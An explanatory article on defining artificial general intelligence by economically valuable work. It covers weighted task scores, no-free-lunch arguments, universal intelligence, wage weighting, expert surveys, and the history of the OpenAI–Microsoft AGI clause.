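# Defining General AI by Economically Valuable Work

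## Why a definition of general AI needs a list of weighted tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of things about as well as people can, unlike a system built for a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers and companies have used the term for about two decades without agreeing on a definition. Some definitions tie it to paid work. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the company's mission, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such definitions are attractive because statisticians already count work and record what it pays, but any oddities in how work is paid carry over into the definition.

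Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality directly, as the breadth and reliability of a system's performance over many tasks, instead of trying to measure intelligence in the abstract. Measuring breadth requires a list of tasks and a weight for each one. Suppose one system translates contracts well but cannot fold laundry, and another folds laundry well but cannot translate contracts. Which system is more general depends on how much each task matters, and examining the systems cannot settle that.

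### The weighted score

The simplest way to combine results on many tasks is a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

The index i runs over the tasks on the list. The success rate pᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that meet some standard, such as that of a competent professional, and lies between 0 and 1. The task weight wᵢ is the share of the total score that depends on task i. Weights are never negative and sum to one, so S also lies between 0 and 1. A task distribution is a list of tasks with their weights.

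Suppose the translation system succeeds on 90% of contracts and 10% of laundry, while the laundry system succeeds on 10% of contracts and 90% of laundry. With equal weights, both score 0.5. If contracts have a weight of 0.8 and laundry 0.2, the translation system scores 0.74 and the laundry system 0.26. If laundry has the weight of 0.8 instead, the laundry system scores 0.74 and the translation system 0.26.

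A definition that leaves out weights still implies a choice of them, because a plain average gives every task the same weight. The result then depends on how someone happened to collect the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, avoids equal weights for this reason, since its public task set has five tasks from each occupation, whatever the size of that occupation's sector. Tasks also differ greatly in value. Those in the public part of *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, range from an estimated value of about $13 to $4,114. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office-software tasks, reports the same results in three ways: as a plain sum of task scores, as a sum weighted by the human hours each task takes, and as a sum weighted by each task's estimated market price. (Dividing each total by the sum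 of its weights gives S.) An agent that handles many quick, cheap tasks can lead on the first measure and trail on the third.

### Why equal weights over every problem fail

A definition can't avoid relying on judgement by listing every conceivable problem and counting them all equally, because no method would then come out ahead. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready proved in 1995 that all methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average over all possible problems. Loosely speaking, if method A beats method B on some problems, B beats A on just as many.

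*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets out the version for learning from examples, which is easy to check by hand in a small case. If a world lasts three days and its sky is either blue or green each day, there are eight possible histories, and equal weighting gives each a weight of one eighth. After two blue days, two histories remain, one with a blue third day and one with a green. They have equal weight, so predicting either color is right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter observe that, on this assumption, even a thousand years of blue skies would leave green exactly as likely as blue tomorrow. With k possible answers, every method has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on unseen cases, the same as random guessing.

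If all such problems have equal weight, every learner gets the same weighted score S, including the coin-flipper, because almost all the problems are noise with no pattern to find. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also point to a more basic obstacle, which is that equal positive weights on an infinite list of environments cannot add up to one.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that the theorems are valuable for analyzing unequal distributions, because they expose the assumption about problems behind any claim that one method is better than another. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who objects that people who adopt equal weights are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". Equal weighting is therefore a strong assumption, and the theorems do not show that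 the world is patternless. The same paper argues that any distribution needs a justification, so anyone who proposes a measure of generality has to justify its weights, whether they come from mathematics or from payrolls.

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this point. LeCun, then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept of general intelligence because human intelligence is itself specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, and that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But Hassabis also granted, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the "target distribution" it learns. LeCun later made his case in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues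 (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions that claim true generality, and adds that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for any of them.

Both camps therefore accept that there is a target distribution, and much of the remaining dispute is over whether "general" is a fair word for doing well on it. The no-free-lunch argument loses most of its force against a definition with explicit weights. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the practical relevance of the result depends on which problems the real world contains and how well they suit the learner.

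### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's own remedy was to give simple environments more weight than complex ones. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and it corresponds to the success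 rate in S.

The weight is the term 2 to the power −K(μ). K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. Universal intelligence is thus a weighted score with an infinite list. (Its weights sum to at most one, where those in S sum to exactly one, but this makes no difference to how agents rank.)

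The justification for simplicity weights is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People shown the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which hardly anyone would call the intelligent answer. Under simplicity weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average, and learning becomes possible again. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, though they describe this result as extremely weak. The formula also gives sensible results for narrow machines. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is lower than that of a crude agent that keeps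 a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter programs without ever establishing that the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

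Approximation might get around that difficulty, but the choice of reference computer is a harder problem, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much can depend on this choice. It constructs an environment in which one opening move brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none, and gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that opens with one of these two moves then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. With a suitable choice of machine, even an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little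 for highly capable agents. But neither paper has a satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are natural.

Weighting environments by simplicity suits a theory of an ideal learner, but even if everyone agreed on the machine, the resulting score would give almost no information about whether an AI can do useful work, such as running a payroll. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Describing a hospital ward or a tax office on its own would take far more, so its weight would be negligible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification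 for the formula.

### Weighting by importance to people

The other main remedy is to weight tasks by how much people care about getting them done. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Definitions based on paid work belong to the last class. Their lists are finite and the tasks on them are full of patterns, so the no-free-lunch theorem is no obstacle. These definitions do need a measure of importance, and they can use what people pay to have a task done, which no AI researcher had to invent.

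Pay is the most natural way to weight tasks in a definition based on economic value, but other measures are possible. *Working with AI* (2025), for example, builds weights from workers' own ratings of their tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as drafting a lease or bathing a patient. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does, such as nursing. A wage is what an employer pays a worker for a period of work, such as an hour or a year. The wage bill of an occupation is the number of people in it multiplied by their average wage. For the United States, both numbers come from an official survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2024 OEWS Estimates* describe the survey's scope as wage and salary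 workers in nonfarm establishments, which leaves out the self-employed and unpaid workers. An occupation's weight is its wage bill divided by the total wage bill for all occupations, and a score that uses these weights is called wage-weighted.

An invented economy of 100 workers shows what these weights do.

| Group | Workers | Annual pay | Wage bill | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
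| Care workers | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 40% | 20% |
| Drivers and cleaners | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 30% | 20% |
| Office analysts | 20 | $90,000 | $1.8 million | 20% | 30% |
| Licensed professionals | 10 | $180,000 | $1.8 million | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 100 | | $6.0 million | 100% | 100% |

If each group's work counts as a single task, an AI system that can do everything the analysts and professionals do, but nothing the other two groups do, covers 30% of the jobs and 60% of the wages. Its S is 0.3 when tasks are weighted by jobs and 0.6 when they are weighted by wages. A robot that can care, drive and clean but can't do office work covers the other 70% of the jobs and 40% of the wages, so it scores much higher than the office system when tasks are weighted by jobs, but lower when they are weighted by wages. In the wage-weighted score, one professional counts for as much as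 six care workers.

The wage-weighted average also doesn't measure breadth, which the word "general" was meant to convey. A third system that succeeded on 60% of attempts in all four groups would have the same score, 0.6, as the office system that cannot lift a patient or drive a van. A definition that requires breadth therefore needs a rule besides the weights, such as a minimum success rate in every occupation.

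## Definitions of general AI that refer to paid work

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing Alan Turing's test with an "employment test" that would judge machines by the jobs they can do. A machine passes Turing's test, then the best-known test of machine intelligence, if people who converse with it take it for a person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes Nilsson's first version of the employment test: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed ..." Researchers would track progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could perform acceptably.

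Nilsson's fraction is the weighted score S with every job weighted equally. Pay helps decide which jobs are included but doesn't affect their weights. If a "job" means an occupation, one with 500 workers counts as much as one with 3 million.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson asked whether machines capable of reasoning and judgement would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment. In 2005, he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated" (quoted in Brynjolfsson 2022).

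Nilsson then softened the test so that machines need only be able to do the jobs, whether or not any employer used them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. With this change, the test no longer depends on how quickly employers adopt the machines, but someone has to judge whether a machine could do a job without seeing it employed. MIRI suggested a standard list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

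MIRI considered Nilsson's employment test the hardest of the four tests it compared. The others were a 30-minute version of Turing's test, a test of whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and a test of whether a robot can earn a university degree. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of the employment test.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson had asked for acceptable performance and reported a fraction, while the Charter requires machines to do better than people and sets a threshold at "most". It also counts valuable work instead of jobs, which brings in the question of what the work is worth. (Nearly every word of the phrase has more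 than one reading.)

The Charter gives no reason for choosing paid work. Its other commitments suggest one, since they concern AGI's effects on society: who receives the benefits, whether power becomes concentrated, and whether a race between developers leaves too little time for safety. Those effects depend more on how much human work a system can take over than on how closely its reasoning resembles a person's.

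In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. Fortune (2025) summarised OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This summary leaves out physical work and requires the system only to match people, while OpenAI's definition requires it to outperform them.

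### Every task and every occupation

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked AI experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led a larger survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. The survey asked about human-level performance in two ways.

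Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined in this survey as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

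The combined forecasts place full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, but it should come at the same time or earlier. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

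The 2016 survey had also produced a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical occupations, the respondents' own field. Thinking through specific cases may have made respondents more cautious. Some may also have read "full automation" as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

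*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, contains that last misreading. It says the full-automation estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question had expressly ruled out.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. None of these dates is a precise estimate, and the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is better evidence of how wording affects answers than of the order in which machines will master them.

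The forecast date for AI being able to do every task changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2026 review of forecasting methods reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power are now in the 2030s.

An expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026 forecast a later date for AGI under a more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.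 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

This definition does not use wage weights. It sets a minimum for each occupation, so a system that fails at a badly paid office job cannot compensate by excelling at a well-paid one. It is easier to meet than the survey question about every task in that it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than the worker, but harder in that the machine has to outperform a very good professional. The 2050 date therefore does not contradict the estimates that fall in the 2030s, which come from different methods and often different definitions.

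### Transformative AI and the remote worker

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016. He defined it by its effects on the world, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was deciding how a philanthropic funder should set its priorities, and he wanted the term to include AI that changes the world while still lacking many human abilities.

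Karnofsky's more detailed definition of transformative AI includes paid work as one of several ways to qualify. An AI qualifies if it can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total world wages. Fixing the year avoids Nilsson's problem of jobs that disappear. Accepting either jobs or wages avoids a choice of weights, but it also means that two systems can both qualify when neither can do any of the other's work. In the invented economy of 100 workers described earlier, this happens with the office system, which covers 60% of wages, and the robot, which covers 70% of jobs.

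Other definitions are based on whether an employer could hire the system, rather than on a list of jobs. In 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described AGI as the equivalent of a median human who could be hired as a co-worker and do anything a remote colleague does on a computer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" for an agent that a company could onboard like a new employee, give access to its software and messages, and leave to work on projects.

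These definitions measure AI by the jobs it can fill. A new employee has to learn unwritten procedures, ask the right people for help and notice when a project is going wrong, all of which a list of separate tasks can easily miss. Employers also have long experience judging whether a hire has worked out. But definitions limited to remote work deliberately exclude nursing, building and cleaning, and success in one job is weak evidence of broad ability, since an agent that does well in an accounts department might be useless in a newsroom.

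### What depended on the definition

OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To apply the promise, OpenAI would have to forecast when a rival's systems will outperform people at most economically valuable work.

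Much more money depended on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research. The 36-page 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract repeats the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word.

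A phrase that works in a mission statement can cause problems as a condition in a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such a condition without deploying the system, or while legal and ethical concerns slowed its use. For years OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it prematurely.

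The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies included a financial test for AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put that total at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agreement added this test to wording much like the Charter's. In both accounts, the profit test was a necessary condition for AGI.

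Evidence from the Musk trial makes the amount in The Information's report credible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that contain that target, for investments of about $13 billion. California Insider adds that the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. These documents concern what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so they do not confirm that the contract tied AGI to the reported amount. If the AGI threshold did follow Microsoft's target, it would have doubled in about four years regardless of what AI systems could do.

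Profit is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of capability. If several companies had systems that could do most paid work, competition might leave each of them with thin margins. A company might also earn $100 billion from a product that is far from general. The reported clause refers to an ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's systems had that ability.

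In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so a verified declaration would no longer end all of Microsoft's rights. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

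Two months later, the condition lost most of its force. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, both interpret the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

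### OpenAI's principles of 2026

The day before that announcement, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (2026). In it, Altman uses the term AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and does not define it. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But Altman writes that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", which suggests a series of steps rather than the Charter's single threshold. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is also missing. Altman expects only periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further.

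heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reads the document as a turn away from AGI as the "holy grail" and towards questions of power and prosperity. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, however. It was still on the company's website in June 2026 with its definition intact, so the company has an older text that defines AGI and a newer one that hardly uses the word.

OpenAI still uses the term. In the June 2026 plan *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promise everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". This is compatible with the Charter, because a system can outperform people at most work without anyone using it to replace them. But the company is now planning for AGI while rejecting full automation, the outcome its definition most readily brings to mind.

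### Arguments for and against using paid work

The best argument for these definitions is that earlier milestones failed. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines went on to beat the best players without becoming useful for much else. MIRI gives self-driving cars as a similar example, since Google's early cars relied on detailed maps of almost every road they used, a shortcut that MIRI's author would not have thought of in the 1960s. A developer can find a shortcut to passing one test, and can train a system on exam questions, but it is much harder to find shortcuts for thousands of different jobs where customers notice bad work. MIRI's own proposal loses some of this advantage because it would reintroduce exams.

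Paid work is also observable, and governments and workers have reason to care whether AI can do it, even if philosophers never agree on what thinking is. The blogger amistrongeryet argues in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job".

One weakness of these definitions is that a large enough collection of narrow programs could meet them. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI" that joins many specialised systems together and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. If its builders kept adding programs until it covered every job on the list, it would pass Nilsson's test, and arguably the Charter's, but it might be unable to do a new occupation. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, but the fraction of jobs a machine can do is the same whether it learned them or its builders programmed them in one by one. Definitions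 based on whether a machine can be onboarded like a new worker handle this case better.

Brynjolfsson warns that pursuing AI that imitates and replaces workers can lead to a "Turing Trap", in which wealth and power become concentrated until those without power have no way to improve their position. Replacing workers counts as progress under a definition that scores machines by how much human work they can take over, while a tool that lets a nurse do something no nurse could do before does not count. This is a good reason not to use the definition as a target, though it does not make the definition inaccurate.

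Others think paid work is the wrong measure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, because the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. One of his examples is inventing a game as deep as Go, rather than winning at Go. Almost nobody is paid to invent board games, so that ability would barely affect a wage-weighted score. Hassabis's standard needs no weights, because a system that lacks even one of the abilities fails. But it does need an agreed list of abilities, and a system that had already transformed the economy might not qualify as AGI under it.

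Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale in 2023 instead of a single threshold. Its levels run from "emerging" through "competent", which means at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". To be rated at a level, a general system must perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues object to defining general AI by economic value because it may not capture abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, and because realising that value requires deployment, which law or custom may prevent even when a system is capable. Nilsson's revised test and the instructions in Grace's surveys already avoid the second objection because they concern only what machines could do. The first objection is harder to answer, but the levels do not settle it either, because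 Morris and colleagues do not specify exactly which tasks count or how many of them a system must master.

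## What "most economically valuable work" can mean

Two people can accept OpenAI's definition of AGI, agree on every fact about a system, and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the Charter's wording leaves open the boundaries of occupations, the quality of the work, supervision, cost and time. Anyone who applies the definition has to specify these, and their choices can change whether a system counts as AGI.

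### What "most" counts

"Economically valuable" can be a filter or a weight. As a filter, it includes any work that someone pays for, and "most" can mean most jobs, hours or tasks. As a weight, it makes better-paid work count for more, and "most" means most of the total pay. In the invented economy of 100 workers, office work earns 60% of wages but makes up only 30% of jobs, so a system that does all of it passes by wages and fails by jobs. If the care workers work 20 hours a week and everyone else works 40, office work takes up 37.5% of the hours, so the system also fails by hours.

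A count of tasks is the least stable measure because it depends on how finely the work is divided. If each group has one task, the office system does two of the four, which is exactly half and falls short of "most". If the analysts' work is split into research, modelling and reporting, the system does four of six and passes, although neither the system nor the economy has changed.

"Most" can also mean barely more than half or nearly all. Aguilera Briones describes a common forecasting threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. The office system would fall short of that threshold on any of these counts.

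The Charter's condition also differs from the weighted score S, which averages success rates. The Charter asks whether a system beats people at each task, and then how much of the work those tasks make up:

$$M = \sum_i w_i \, b_i$$

Here wᵢ is the task weight, and bᵢ is 1 if the system outperforms people at task i and 0 if it does not. If "most" means a majority, a system passes when M is greater than one half. The system that succeeds on 60% of attempts in all four groups of the invented economy has an S of 0.6, but if human workers succeed on 80% of attempts, it outperforms them at no task and its M is zero. A system that succeeds 15% of the time gets full credit for a task so hard that people succeed only 10% of the time.

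### Better at what, and than whom

Suppose a translator charges $500 per contract and makes a serious error in one contract out of 100. A program costs $5 per contract, finishes in minutes and makes a serious error in five out of 100. The program is cheaper and faster but less accurate, so a buyer has to put a price on errors to decide which is better overall. If a serious error costs $5,000, the expected cost of a contract is $550 with the translator and $255 with the program. If an error costs $50,000, the figures are $1,000 and $2,505. The expected costs are equal when an error costs about $12,400, so the same program might outperform people at translating leases but not merger agreements.

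Grace's survey and the Forecasting Research Institute partly define what counts as doing better than people by limiting what the machine may cost. The Charter doesn't mention cost or say whether a system has to do better on every measure.

The word "humans" is just as open to interpretation. The median adult cannot translate a contract, so even a bad program outperforms that person. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing programs with skilled adults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists thresholds above their "competent" level at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A program could outperform the median translator but not one in the top tenth.

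The human in the comparison may also use AI. If a professional uses the same system, the system does better work alone only where the professional makes the result worse. That standard is very hard to meet, and it rises whenever the system improves. A cost comparison is easier to pass, because the system only needs the professional to add less value than their time costs. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps the standard from changing by fixing human performance at its 2025 level, though some professionals were already using AI by then.

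### How much supervision, and which year's work

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by founders Brockman and Sutskever about the company's new legal structure, also defines AGI as outperforming people at most such work, but calls the systems "automated" instead. A program that runs on a schedule is automated, but someone else has decided what it should do. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, so a system could be superhuman and still be a tool, the first of their levels of autonomy. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists those levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent.

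How much of a job the system has done depends on how one counts the human work that remains. Suppose a report takes a junior analyst eight hours at $50 an hour. With an AI system, a senior colleague spends one hour at $200 specifying the report and checking it. The system has removed seven-eighths of the hours but only half of the labour cost. Under a strict rule it has not done the job, because a person still decided what was needed and whether the result was good enough. A fairer rule would count against the system only the supervision beyond what an employee needs, since junior analysts get instructions and reviews too.

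"Work" needs a date as well. It may mean the tasks people do for pay today, or whatever they would do once machines had taken over those tasks. With a moving list, a system could pass one year and fail the next because people had shifted to work it could not do. A fixed list prevents this, at the price of eventually testing machines on jobs that nobody has. (Wages change too, so a wage-weighted list needs a year for its pay data.)

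### One general system or many narrow ones

The word "systems" in the Charter is plural, and Aguilera Briones takes definitions of this type to cover a collection of systems as well as a single one. On that reading, a large enough version of MIRI's Kludge AI could meet the definition.

General ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of them general, that pass work to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the parts. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse trends, and the first combines the results. They credit an earlier version of the idea to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities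 were more likely to come from many limited services working together than from one all-purpose agent.

Tomašev and colleagues would call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it could routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. This separates it from a kludge, which can do only what its separate programs can do. They also count a group that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks. This weaker sense is too generous for a definition based on paid work, since a company whose software manager directs human cleaners has not automated cleaning.

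One way to rule out a patchwork of narrow programs is to require a single system. This needs a rule about where a system ends, because AI assistants already use search engines, calculators and other models. A tester could ask the system to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe what it is doing while it plays a video game, which a set of unconnected programs could not do. A better test would be to give the system the training a new employee would get for a job that did not exist when the developer built it. A set of programs that could only do existing jobs would fail. If a patchwork could learn the new job, it would pass, and it is hard to see why the number of its parts should matter.

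### A very profitable trading system

If "valuable" means profitable, a narrow system might meet the definition. For example, a system that earned $100 billion trading securities but could do nothing else would pass a test based only on profit. But its wage-weighted score could be no higher than traders' share of total wages, however much money it made. Its profit also might not measure the value of its trading, since much of it could come from other traders' losses.

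The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have excluded this system because, according to The Decoder, profit was only one of the agreement's conditions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) discusses the profit test without the other conditions and calls it a significant departure from the Charter's definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects profit as a measure because a narrow technology can earn billions, as the iPhone does.

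Wage weights deal with the trading system, but they still let a system pass by doing well in a few well-paid sectors. Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by cognitive abilities, try to secure breadth by giving ten abilities 10% of the score each. They acknowledge that a system could then score 90% with no ability to store long-term memories, which would leave it badly impaired, so equal weights encourage breadth but don't guarantee it. Requiring a minimum in every sector would guarantee it, and in the invented economy would exclude both the office system and the robot. However, a system could then fail because of a single sector, even if it could do everything except cut hair. Setting the minimum well below half makes that less likely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single cut-off by grading generality in levels.

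Failing the Charter's test is weak evidence that a system is narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI, which matches the versatility of one well-educated adult, from economy-level AI, which can do the work of a whole economy. No one person can outperform surgeons, welders and tax lawyers at their own jobs, so a machine as versatile as any one person could also fail the test.

### Most work and most remote jobs

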